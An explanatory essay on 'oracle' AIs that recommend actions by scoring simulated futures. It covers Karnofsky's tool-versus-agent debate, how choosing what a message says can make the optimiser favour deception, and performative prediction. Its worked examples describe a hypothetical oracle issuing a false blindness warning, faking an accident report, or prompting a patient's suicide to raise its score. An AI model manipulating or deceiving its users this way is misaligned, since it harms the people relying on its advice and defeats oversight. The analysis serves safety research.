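# Oracle AI that recommends actions by optimising a value function over simulated futures: failure modes and the case for restricting its outputs

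## How an oracle turns simulated futures into a recommendation

In the literature on advanced AI, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the definition that most later writers use. An oracle has no robot arms, no bank account and no authority to run other software. A person asks a question, the oracle returns a message, and any further effect comes from people reading the message and acting on it. Researchers who worry about machines far more capable than their makers have discussed the proposal since at least 2005, because they want the benefits of such a machine without letting it act.

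A planning oracle predicts what would follow from each of many candidate actions, gives each predicted future a number, and recommends the action whose future scores highest. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and a critic of the idea. Route-finding software works in a similar way when it compares routes, estimates how long each would take, and displays the quickest. A planning oracle is meant to do the same for medicine, business or public policy, where the predicted futures include many people, among them the person who reads the advice.

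### Oracles that predict, answer and advise

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, describes a confined machine that people can reach only through text messages. The text it sends them is its output channel. An oracle also has an input channel, which carries questions and data, so it is never causally cut off from the world. Writers often assume that the machine sits in a "box" of physical and software barriers around everything except those channels. Arbital's *Oracle* notes that people sometimes treat the study of oracles as the same thing as the study of boxed oracles.

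*Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his four "castes" of AI. An oracle only answers questions, a genie fulfils a wish, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Much of the argument described below arose from the fourth caste, the tool.

Oracles differ in what they compute. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* reproduces a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, that separates predictors, question-answerers and advisors. For a water company facing a dry summer, a predictor would take the company's records and return a probability distribution over future reservoir levels. A question-answerer would take the same data and a question, such as whether the main reservoir will fall below a third of its capacity by August. An advisor would answer the open question of what the company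 should do.

The advisor, unlike the predictor, needs a standard for judging which futures are better. That standard is the value function, which gives each predicted future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. A company that had only a predictor could ask it about each policy in turn and rank the results itself. The managers' value function would then remain unwritten, and they could consider only as many policies as they had time to read about. Automating the ranking removes that limit, but it requires somebody to write the value function down.

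### Karnofsky's program

The clearest statement of the design came out of a charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute deserved support, and discussed the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the call along with several weeks of emails. Karnofsky's first sketch, on 13 May, had two lines: predict the result of a hypothetical action, then print the prediction. That is a predictor. Two days later he compared the system he had in mind to Google Maps, and on 18 May he wrote out a full program. With the names changed to plainer ones, it runs as follows:

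    V = value_function_from(request)
    best_score = lowest possible number
    for each candidate action a:
        future = world_model(a, data)
        score = V(future)
        if score > best_score:
            best_score = score
            best_action = a
    report(best_action)

The first line turns the user's request into a value function. Karnofsky required only human-quality understanding for this step, about what a competent assistant would bring to the same request. The loop then goes through a list of candidate actions, which Karnofsky took as fixed in advance. For each action, the world model uses a fixed body of data to predict what would follow, and the value function scores that predicted future. If the score is the best so far, the program stores the action and its score. After the loop, the last line displays the highest-scoring action. Karnofsky imagined a display that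 breaks the action into component parts and shows predictions for different dates and under different assumptions.

In symbols, the loop computes

a* = argmax over a in A of E[ V(F) | a ]

where A is the set of candidate actions and a is any one member of it. F is the future, written as a random quantity because the world model cannot be certain what will happen. V(F) is the number that the value function gives to that future. The vertical bar means "given that", so E[ V(F) | a ] is the average score over all the futures that the world model thinks possible given action a, with each future weighted by its probability. "Argmax" picks out the action that makes this average largest, as opposed to the size of the average, and a* is the action the oracle reports. Written out, the average is the sum, over every possible future f, of P(f | a, D) × V(f), where D is the data and P is the world model's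 probability.

The formula averages over possible outcomes, while the program predicts a single outcome per action, and this difference can change the recommendation. Suppose one route to the airport saves ten minutes 90% of the time but loses an hour otherwise, while another reliably saves five minutes. A program that scores only the most likely outcome compares ten minutes with five and recommends the first route. Averaging gives the first route a saving of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the second is recommended instead. The formula also doesn't specify whether "given a" means that someone carries out the action or only that the oracle recommends it, and the two can lead to quite different futures.

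Only the last line of the program is specific to an oracle. If "report" is replaced with "execute", the same code drives an autonomous agent. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012) bases an argument on this. It describes a "tool" as software that calculates the highest-scoring action and then summarises the calculation for a user, and an "agent" as software that makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the software summarise instead of act, and Karnofsky held that this was true of nearly all modern software. He also held that a tool has no motive to mislead anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise something in the world.

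Tallinn had already pointed out, in the emails of May 2011, that a system that only reports could easily become one that acts. Someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the oracle and acts on the answers. His example was a loop that queries the oracle about which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed at the time that writing such a program would probably, though not definitely, be easy, but he expected the greater danger to come from a person who used the system to gain power.

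The two also had trouble with the word "oracle". In 2011 Karnofsky called his design a form of oracle. A year later he insisted that it was not one, because the discussions he had read treated an oracle as an agent with its own goals that people hold captive or have carefully designed to be helpful. The program searches for the candidate with the highest score whatever it is called. The real disagreement is about the reporting step, which Karnofsky took to be a neutral display.

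### Four parts that the program leaves unexplained

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012 that the design, taken at face value, has four "magical" components, meaning parts whose workings nobody has specified. They are an understanding of what the user wants, a world model, a planner that finds good actions without trying all of them, and a way of explaining the result.

A user's request is short, but the value function has to score every simulated future. "Keep the taps running at the lowest cost" does not settle how many dead gardens equal one bankrupt farm, or whether an empty reservoir next year counts against a full one now. The function must still give each of these futures a number, even if it ignores the differences between them. Tallinn raised this problem in the emails. Karnofsky thought it was serious for a machine that brings outcomes about but much less serious for one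 that reports, since a user who dislikes the first answer can add a constraint and ask again, as a driver does with a route. Asking again works when the user can see what is wrong with the answer.

Karnofsky regarded the world model as the only part that had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He expected engineers to build it by working out how humans predict and running the same method on faster hardware with more data. Tallinn worried about this part because a world full of intelligent agents is hard to forecast, and a system that does worse than people in some domain cannot predict what individual people will do there. Karnofsky partly agreed, noting that humans are much cleverer than insects but still cannot say exactly where a given insect will go. This concession is awkward for a planning oracle, because its advice always takes effect through somebody's behaviour.

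Yudkowsky doubted the hardware route, using the Rubik's Cube as his example. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to establish that every position can be solved in twenty moves or fewer and to write a program that finds such solutions. They studied the structure of the puzzle and invented algorithms that no human brain runs natively. A faster copy of ordinary human foresight would not have found those solutions directly. An oracle that plans better than people therefore has to be able to do original research, and its world model and planner would be much less familiar than the phrase "human-quality prediction" suggests.

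The oracle then has to explain its recommendation. A chess computer can justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of positions, with a numerical rating at the end of each branch. An oracle might name a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, and doctors may be unable to check the claim by reasoning. Something has to condense the calculation into a page that a person can follow, which means choosing what to leave out. Unlike Karnofsky, Yudkowsky did not trust a person's judgement of that page to catch bad plans.

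### The planner cannot try everything

The loop in the program visits every candidate, which no real planner could do. If the water company can adopt or reject each of a hundred measures, it has 2 to the power of 100 possible policies, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that simulated a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. This example is small compared with the problems the proposal is meant for, since it leaves out timing, wording and the order of events.

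Route planners avoid listing every route by pruning. A standard method called A* keeps a set of partly built routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of travel time so far and estimated time remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* is guaranteed to return the fastest route without searching most of the map. When this is still too slow, a programmer can multiply the estimate by a weight greater than one, so that the search heads more directly for the destination. The guarantee is then weaker, and with a weight of 1.5, the software may return a route that takes up to 60 minutes when the fastest takes 40.

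For open-ended questions there is usually no such estimate and no guarantee. The planner has to generate a limited sample of candidates by some method of its own, and what the oracle reports is the best of that sample:

â = argmax over a in S of E[ V(F) | a ]

Here S is the set of candidates that the search produced, and â is the winner within it. The answer depends on the value function, the world model and the procedure that filled S, whereas the idealised formula seemed to involve only the first two. For example, two water companies could use the same value function and world model, but one might search by varying past drought orders and the other by assembling plans from individual measures. Even if each search correctly identifies the best option in its own set, the first may return last decade's hosepipe ban with new dates, while the second may propose a tariff that no one has tried.

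Yudkowsky said that a planning oracle returns something between what scores well and what its algorithm can easily generate. So a designer can check every line of the value function and still not know what sort of advice to expect. Karnofsky wanted the tool to show other high-scoring actions next to the top one, so that the user could compare them. This doesn't help much, because those actions also come from S, and a good plan that the search never generated won't appear.

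Time limits have the same effect. A search that builds plans step by step and stops after a minute will tend to return short plans. It may recommend something quite different if it runs overnight.

### From Bostrom's oracle to the assessment of 2012

The name "oracle" goes back to Bostrom. In *Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 post to a mailing list on advanced AI, he replied to a participant who had already called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom thought "preferred" might be too strong, but he took the idea seriously because it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering a question under simple constraints than the goal of remaking the world in line with humanity's deeper wishes. He imagined telling the oracle to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources, and to print it on ten pages. People could then ask what various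 actions would lead to before taking any of them.

The participant, Michael Wilson, had already identified the weak point when he wrote that asking an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality with you as the intermediary. Three years later, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) disputed the assumption that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that finding a correct answer among all possible answers takes a demanding search, as does deciding what to think about and which information to gather. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" notices no goal only because their brain and a well-made watch have done this work in the background. Yudkowsky did not rule out building an oracle, but argued that it would take much of the same difficult work as building a safe agent.

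*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes the strongest opposing case, arguing that a safe oracle is a far easier target than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would all build different autonomous AIs, because each would have to instil its own values. They could agree on a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately, and this shared specification is much shorter. The argument is a good one for predictors and question-answerers. It is weaker for advisors, because the groups would disagree again as soon as they asked what to do, and the value function would have to favour some groups' values over others'. Muehlhauser's taxonomy accordingly rates a safe advisor as no easier to build than an AI that fully shares human values.

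In their journal article Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were more guarded than the companion paper, which calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI and would remain potentially dangerous. (LessWrong paraphrases this as "probably" safer, which is a little stronger than their own summary.)

### Similar parts in current systems

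Systems of 2025 and 2026 contain most of these parts, but rarely together. Some language models draft many answers to a question and use a second, trained model to pick the best. These steps act as a planner and a value function, but the second model usually scores the text of the answer, with no explicit forecast of what would happen if somebody followed it. Planners in robotics and game playing have learned world models and compare predicted futures, but over short horizons and in narrow settings, and they normally carry out the best-scoring action without showing it to anyone first. Developers also have language models play the part of users in order to test assistants, and Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes SimWorld, a simulator from eight universities that combines physical and social dynamics for testing AI agents. These simulations are a long way from the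 world model that the idealised design needs, which would follow a piece of advice through the reader's decision and months of consequences. An ordinary chatbot that recommends a course of action may have weighed some alternatives in its written reasoning, but it has not run Karnofsky's loop.

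## Scoring the action or scoring the message

An oracle's designers have to choose between two meanings of "the best action". The oracle can score each action by what would follow if the user carried it out, or score each message by what would follow if it appeared on the user's screen. Karnofsky does not specify which method his program uses.

In symbols, the two scores are

action score of a = E[ V(F) | the user does a ]

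message score of m = E[ V(F) | the screen shows m ]

where m is any message the oracle could display. The message score is a sum over everything the user might do after reading m:

message score of m = sum over r of P(r | m) × E[ V(F) | m, r ]

Here r is a possible response, such as following or ignoring the advice, and P(r | m) is the probability that the message m leads to that response. The message also appears in the last term because it can affect a person who doesn't act on it, for example by frightening them.

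Unlike the action score, the message score depends on how the reader responds. Changing the message m changes P(r | m), the probability of each response r, so a search for a high message score is partly a search for words that push people towards high-scoring behaviour.

Researchers who design recommendation systems use both scores. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) separates the value of giving a recommendation in an existing workflow, where people may override it, from the value of applying a treatment directly. The two values are equal if everyone does what the system recommends, but otherwise they can rank the options differently. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) scores only the recommendation. In its main example, driver-assistance software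 suggests an acceleration, and the suggestion's score is the average loss over the accelerations drivers choose in response.

### A treatment that most patients refuse

Suppose a clinic asks an oracle how to advise patients with a chronic illness. The value function assigns 100 to a patient who follows a strict treatment, 70 to one who follows a moderate treatment, and 20 to one who does nothing. The oracle could also falsely warn that anyone who refuses the moderate treatment will go blind within a year.

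| Message | What patients do | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the strict treatment" | 30% take it, 70% do nothing | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 |
| "Take the moderate treatment" | 90% take it, 10% do nothing | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 |
| The false warning | Everyone takes the moderate treatment | 70 |

An oracle that scores actions compares 100, 70 and 20 and recommends the strict treatment, and average health ends up at 44. If it scores messages and considers only honest ones, it recommends the moderate treatment, and average health ends up at 65. If it considers every message it could print, it issues the false warning. The program has not malfunctioned, because its value function counts only health and the lie improves average health by five points. A lie that got everyone to take the strict treatment would score 100, and a wider search would be more likely to find one.

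A self-defeating recommendation is advice that would be good if carried out as simulated, but giving it prevents the simulated result. Advising the strict treatment is an example. The simulated patient followed the strict treatment, but seven out of ten patients given this advice do nothing. Most of those who do nothing would have accepted a milder treatment.

Ma and colleagues point out that what people do when they ignore advice matters, as well as how many ignore it. If the 70% who refuse the strict treatment took the moderate one instead of nothing, recommending the strict treatment would average 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = 79, which is better than both the moderate recommendation and the lie. If those who refuse do nothing, more than 56% of patients would have to accept the strict treatment before it became the better honest recommendation.

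An oracle can sometimes choose correctly without knowing these details. Suppose it knows only that at least 80% of patients follow whatever advice they get, and that the others pick one of the three options in some unknown way. Recommending the strict treatment then averages at least 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, while recommending the moderate one averages at most 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76. Ma and colleagues derive a screening rule of this kind, which discards recommendations that cannot be the best without needing any records of past behaviour. They tested their method only on simulated drivers and assume that people's responses don't change while the records accumulate.

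The two scores also rank actions the same way whenever people treat every recommendation alike. If a fraction p of users follow any advice and the rest do something worth b, the message score of recommending a is p × (action score of a) + (1 − p) × b. Since p and b are the same for every action, the ranking doesn't change. The clinic's problem arises because patients are less willing to accept one treatment than another.

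Advice with several steps can go wrong even when people follow each step equally often. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) describe a doctor who follows each recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps to their usual practice. The software recommends a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one if the doctor follows it up correctly, but the doctor's usual practice doesn't include the correct follow-up. With future rewards discounted by half at each step, the old practice scores 0.50 and the new plan scores 0.55 if the doctor follows it throughout. If the doctor follows each step half the time, the score falls to 0.275, because many patients start the new treatment and then get the wrong follow-up. The advice is better than no advice only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet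 also prove that for any compliance rate below 100%, there are problems in which such advice does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin.

Partial compliance is common. The same paper cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. It also reports a case in which predicting people's responses improved results without deceiving anybody. Alibaba's packing software recommends a box size for each order, and researchers changed its recommendations for orders where workers seemed likely to overrule it. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

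People sometimes override advice because they know something that the software doesn't. In the merchants' case, overriding reduced profitability by 5.8% on average but raised it for products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them. Della Penna gives a simple example in which such knowledge makes the message score the better guide. Each of two treatments is right for half of all patients, and a clinician can tell which patient needs which, but the software cannot. If the software recommended one treatment for everyone, it would be right half the time, whereas the message "use your judgement" would lead to the right treatment every time. An oracle that scores only treatments would never consider that message, because it is not a treatment.

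### A thousand drivers and two roads

In the clinic, one patient's decision doesn't affect what the treatment does for another, but in traffic, one driver's choice of route can affect how long other drivers take. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning. The main road always takes 20 minutes, and the side road takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it. If everyone now takes the main road, a simulation of one driver switching to the side road gives a trip of just over 10 minutes. The action score therefore favours the side road for each driver considered alone. If the oracle sends this advice to all 1,000 drivers and they follow it, the side road takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes.

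This recommendation defeats itself even though every driver follows it. The simulation changed one driver's action and held the others' fixed, but the oracle was sending all of them the same message.

To find the best division of traffic, add up everyone's travel time:

total = n × (10 + n/50) + 20 × (1,000 − n) = 20,000 − 10n + n²/50

The total is lowest when n = 250. The side road then takes 15 minutes, and the drivers spend 18,750 minutes in total, compared with 20,000 if everyone takes the main road and 30,000 if everyone takes the side road. Giving every driver the same recommendation can't produce this result, so the oracle has to choose what share of drivers to send each way. In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), the planner chooses shares of this kind because it must commit before it knows how many people will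 travel. The right shares also depend on compliance. If only 60% of the drivers sent to the side road go there and the rest take the main road, the oracle should send 417 drivers to the side road to get 250.

Each of the 750 drivers on the main road could save almost five minutes by switching, so they have a reason to disobey. A correlated equilibrium is a way of assigning recommendations so that nobody expects to gain by ignoring theirs while the others follow. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) uses this condition to describe when everyone is willing to comply. Here, it requires about 500 drivers on each road, so that both roads take about 20 minutes and switching saves almost nothing.

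The saving of 1,250 minutes therefore depends on 750 people accepting a slower journey than they could have had. An honest oracle might persuade drivers to take turns, each using the side road one morning in four. Everyone would average 18.75 minutes, although on any given morning most drivers could still save time by using the side road out of turn. A false report of an accident on the side road would keep them off it more easily, and a message score that counts only minutes would rate the two methods equally if they produced the same traffic.

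### The patient who learns that death is certain

A LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, took the same problem to an extreme. A commenter called Viliam_Bur argued that planning and acting are not always separate, because speaking to someone is an action. If a machine can predict how people react to its words, finding the cheapest solution becomes finding the solution and the way of reporting it that together cost the least.

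His example is a patient who asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The oracle replies that he won't get rid of it, that he will soon die in terrible pain, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Whether an oracle would select this answer depends on its value function and on what it scores. Suppose the value function rewards the absence of the disease and subtracts the money spent. A dead patient has no disease by this measure, so the message gets the highest possible score. If the oracle scored actions instead, the same value function would rank the patient's death above every treatment, but the oracle would have to print "die" as its recommendation, and the patient could see that something was wrong. When the oracle scores messages, the patient receives the same mistake as a prognosis.

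Another commenter objected that if death counts as getting rid of the disease, then the answer "you won't" is false. Viliam_Bur replied that the designers might have asked for the cheapest answer among those that are technically correct. This is a different value function, and it doesn't include the patient's recovery. The prediction of an early death is self-fulfilling, since it is correct because the patient read it. Under the value function that rewards the absence of disease, by contrast, the oracle would choose the message whether it was true or false.

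Giving proper weight to the patient's life in the value function would rule out the answer, but not necessarily the false warning in the clinic, which leaves every patient alive and most of them healthier.

The same critic also thought that somebody would have to program such behaviour deliberately, because a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no motive to mislead depends on the same separation. The claim is correct for a program that searches over treatments and prints the highest-scoring one in a fixed format, but not for one whose designers let the search choose the wording as well. Designers have a good reason to do that, because in the clinic, taking the patients' reactions into account raises the average from 44 to 65.

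### Rewarding the right reaction

Designers who let the oracle choose its wording need a standard for a good report. The obvious standards concern the reader, and the oracle can satisfy each of them in a way the designers didn't intend.

If the value function measures the user's happiness, a comforting falsehood scores higher than an unwelcome truth. Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Karnofsky that the search would also favour persuading the user to take drugs.

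Understanding is harder to measure, and most practical measures rely on what the reader says afterwards. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, considered the rule that a summary is good if people in the future would agree that it was. Under this rule, a plan that changes people's minds until they agree would score very well, whatever else it did to them. Even an honest test of comprehension favours plans that are easy to explain, and some of the best plans may not be. Armstrong concluded that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem, since the definition of a good summary has to do the job that a carefully designed value function does in an autonomous agent.

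An oracle could score each message by how closely the reader's expectations match what later happens. This seems safer, but the oracle can still improve the match by changing what happens, as it does in Viliam_Bur's example, or by favouring futures that are easy to foresee. For example, if doctors know the course of an untreated illness well but the effects of treatment vary from patient to patient, a patient who does nothing will hold more accurate beliefs than one who seeks help.

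Combining several standards avoids these faults, but the designers must then decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose the clinic adds w points to the score of any message that contains no false statement. The honest recommendation then scores 65 + w and the false warning scores 70, so the oracle chooses the honest one if w is above 5. If the oracle later finds a lie that gets everyone to take the strict treatment, w has to be above 35. The designers could instead require honesty whatever the gain in health, but they would still have to define it well enough for a program to apply.

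### What people happen to do and what somebody brings about

The phrase "given that the user does a" has a further ambiguity, which affects even an oracle that ignores its readers. The world model may predict what happens to the kind of people who do a, as ordinary statistical prediction does, but advice requires predicting what would happen if somebody caused this user to do a.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give a medical case in which the two point in opposite directions. Researchers in New Zealand used the records of more than 400,000 people to predict cardiovascular disease over five years. For one woman who smokes and takes medicine for her blood pressure, the model gives a risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the entry for medication, so that she no longer takes it, the risk falls to 8%. An oracle that searched this model for the lowest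 risk would tell her to stop taking the medicine. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribe it to people who have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't record and which raises the risk of disease.

A smaller invented example shows how this happens. Of 2,000 people, half have a history of high blood pressure. Doctors give the medicine to 800 of the 1,000 people with a history and to 200 of the 1,000 without. Among people with a history, 20% of those on the medicine fall ill, compared with 30% of those off it. Among the others, the figures are 5% and 8%. The medicine helps in both groups, but overall 170 of the 1,000 people who take it fall ill (17%), compared with 124 of the 1,000 who don't (12.4%).

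To predict what would happen if everyone took the medicine, the oracle has to average the rates for people on it using the make-up of the whole population. That gives half of 20% plus half of 5%, or 12.5%. If nobody took it, the same method gives 19%. In symbols, with h standing for a person's history, the observed and brought-about predictions are

P(ill | a) = sum over h of P(ill | a, h) × P(h | a)

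P(ill | do a) = sum over h of P(ill | a, h) × P(h)

where "do a" is the usual notation for bringing an action about. The formulas differ only in the last factor, and they recommend opposite actions. The correction works here because history is the only relevant difference between the people who take the medicine and the people who don't. In real data there may be others that nobody recorded.

A well-known model of deaths from pneumonia had a similar fault. Its designers wanted it to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been giving them intensive treatment, which they would have lost if sent home. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats the case as a spurious correlation that would not hold up elsewhere. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between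 Sites?* (2023) gives a diagnosis that is more useful here. It criticises later researchers for adjusting the model's weight for asthma by hand, because the model predicted who would survive with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. Correcting one weight leaves the same mistake in place for every other kind of patient whom hospitals treat differently.

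The distinction also applies to messages. Suppose an oracle has advised people to evacuate a town only when a flood was coming. In the records, many people died after it gave this advice and very few died after it told people to stay at home. A world model that treats the message as an observed event will give "evacuate" a low score, although displaying it would save lives. The message score must therefore estimate what would follow if the operators made the screen show m.

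Random assignment is the most reliable way to get such estimates. If a clinic randomly chose which of several honest messages each patient saw, the groups would be similar, and any difference in their results would be due to the message. This is practical for a common illness but not for a decision that a government makes only once.

### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to assume full compliance and score only actions. This delivers 44 in the clinic and a half-hour journey on the side road, but it also removes the oracle's incentive to give the false warning, because a message gets no credit for its effect on the reader. Della Penna notes that trial participants may not want "opaque nudges" to improve their results, and may prefer a treatment rule they can understand and contest. The clinic's staff can also deal with refusals themselves, for example by offering the moderate treatment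 when a patient won't accept the strict one. This works only if someone is there to notice the refusal and the patient has a second chance.

Full compliance also has to mean causing the treatment to happen. If the figure of 100 comes from past patients who completed the strict treatment, it may be too high for everyone else, because people who can keep to a demanding routine may have been healthier to begin with.

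Alternatively, the designers could let the oracle predict how people will respond but allow it only true messages. In the clinic this gives 65 and excludes the false warning. This rule still allows a true statement with much the same effect, such as "some patients who refused the moderate treatment went blind", which is accurate if it has happened twice. It also allows the message in Viliam_Bur's example if a prediction counts as true when it comes true.

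*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far someone can steer a decision while reporting honestly. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge knows this. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but must report its result truthfully. An investigation that settled every case would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60 defendants are convicted. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

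An oracle that selects which true facts to display is in a position like the prosecutor's. The judge in the model has an advantage over most users, because she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws the correct conclusion from its result. A patient who reads three true sentences doesn't know which others the oracle left out.

The oracle could also show several options and leave the choice to the user. Suppose the clinic gives patients a page describing both treatments and stating how many people complete each. If 40% then choose the strict treatment, 55% choose the moderate one and 5% do nothing, the average is 79.5, which is better than with the lie. If the longer page puts people off, so that 20% choose the strict treatment, 40% the moderate one and 40% nothing, the average is 56. The clinic would have to try the page to find out how patients respond.

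An oracle can optimise a list of options just as it can any other message. Armstrong suggested that a machine that keeps revising its list in response to predicted reactions might settle on one with an option so attractive that readers feel compelled to take it, though he wasn't sure this would happen. He also noted that if the machine predicts that nobody will choose a certain plan, its score gives it no reason to describe that plan accurately. Commenters on his article distinguished between an oracle that lists the plans that would score highest if someone carried them out and one that chooses its list for its effect on readers, printing whichever list leads to the highest score once people have read it.

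A cautious design would therefore give each treatment an action score, print the results in a fixed format, and include the completion rates as facts. The patient then gets most of the information that made the message score useful, without the oracle having searched for persuasive wording. Someone still has to decide which treatments to list, and a fixed format may not suit a complicated plan.

The same design fails for traffic forecasts. If the page gives 10 minutes for the side road and 20 for the main road, all 1,000 drivers take the side road, and the journey takes 30 minutes. To avoid this, the oracle would have to find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Here, that forecast is 20 minutes for each road, with 500 drivers on each, and it gives drivers no reason to prefer either.

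## When the forecasts behind the advice are rewarded for accuracy

To rank actions, an oracle needs forecasts of what each one would lead to. Engineers usually produce such forecasts by having a program make many predictions and rewarding it for how close they come to what happened. One apparent safety advantage over rewarding good outcomes is that nobody has to write down which futures are good. But because people react to an oracle's forecasts, the program can raise its score either by predicting events better or by making events easier to predict.

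### Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because somebody announced it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a central bank that predicts a recession, after which companies build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. Announcing a prediction can also stop it from coming true. In the summer of 2014, one prominent forecast was that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, the forecast helped to set off the international response that prevented this. The forecast assumed that nobody would intervene further, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but it would have scored badly against the final count.

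The Predict-O-Matic in that title comes from a short story by Abram Demski, an AI researcher, about a machine built only to be accurate. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise, and many people vote according to its election forecasts. Demski also points out that accuracy favours outcomes that are easy to foresee, however bad they are. A machine that minimises prediction error would score very well in a future like George Orwell's image of tyranny, a boot stamping on a human face forever, because that future is easy to predict.

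Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form that later work has adopted. Their first example is a bank that rates a borrower as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely still. Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the pattern of events that follows once people use it. The model's "performative risk" is its average error on those events:

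PR(θ) = E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the events it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the events in D(θ), which the current model produces, so retraining on them leaves it unchanged. A stable model is a fixed point, like the forecast of 20 minutes for each road in the traffic example.

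### Why the best score can go to an inaccurate forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a reward or a penalty. Suppose an oracle announces the probability p of an event whose true chance is q, and its penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the inaccuracy of the forecast. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is 0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, so its best report is p = q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Developers train large language models to minimise the negative of this score.

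When the announcement affects the event, q becomes f(p), the chance of the event after people have heard the forecast p:

expected penalty = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The report now affects both terms. Suppose an oracle announces the chance that a fund-raising appeal will reach its target, and a confident forecast encourages donors, so that f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 70%, because 0.525 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.7, and its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the oracle announces 80% instead, the true chance rises to 72.5%. The forecast is 7.5 points too high, but the event is a little more predictable, and the penalty falls to 0.075² + 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.205. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore announce 80%. (The example is a version of a biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to show that optimal and stable models differ.)

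This is the normal case. At a fixed point p, raising the forecast slightly changes the expected penalty at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of f. This rate is zero only if p is exactly 50% or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome's probability. Everywhere else, the forecaster gains by moving away from the fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, unless it assigns certainty to some outcome.

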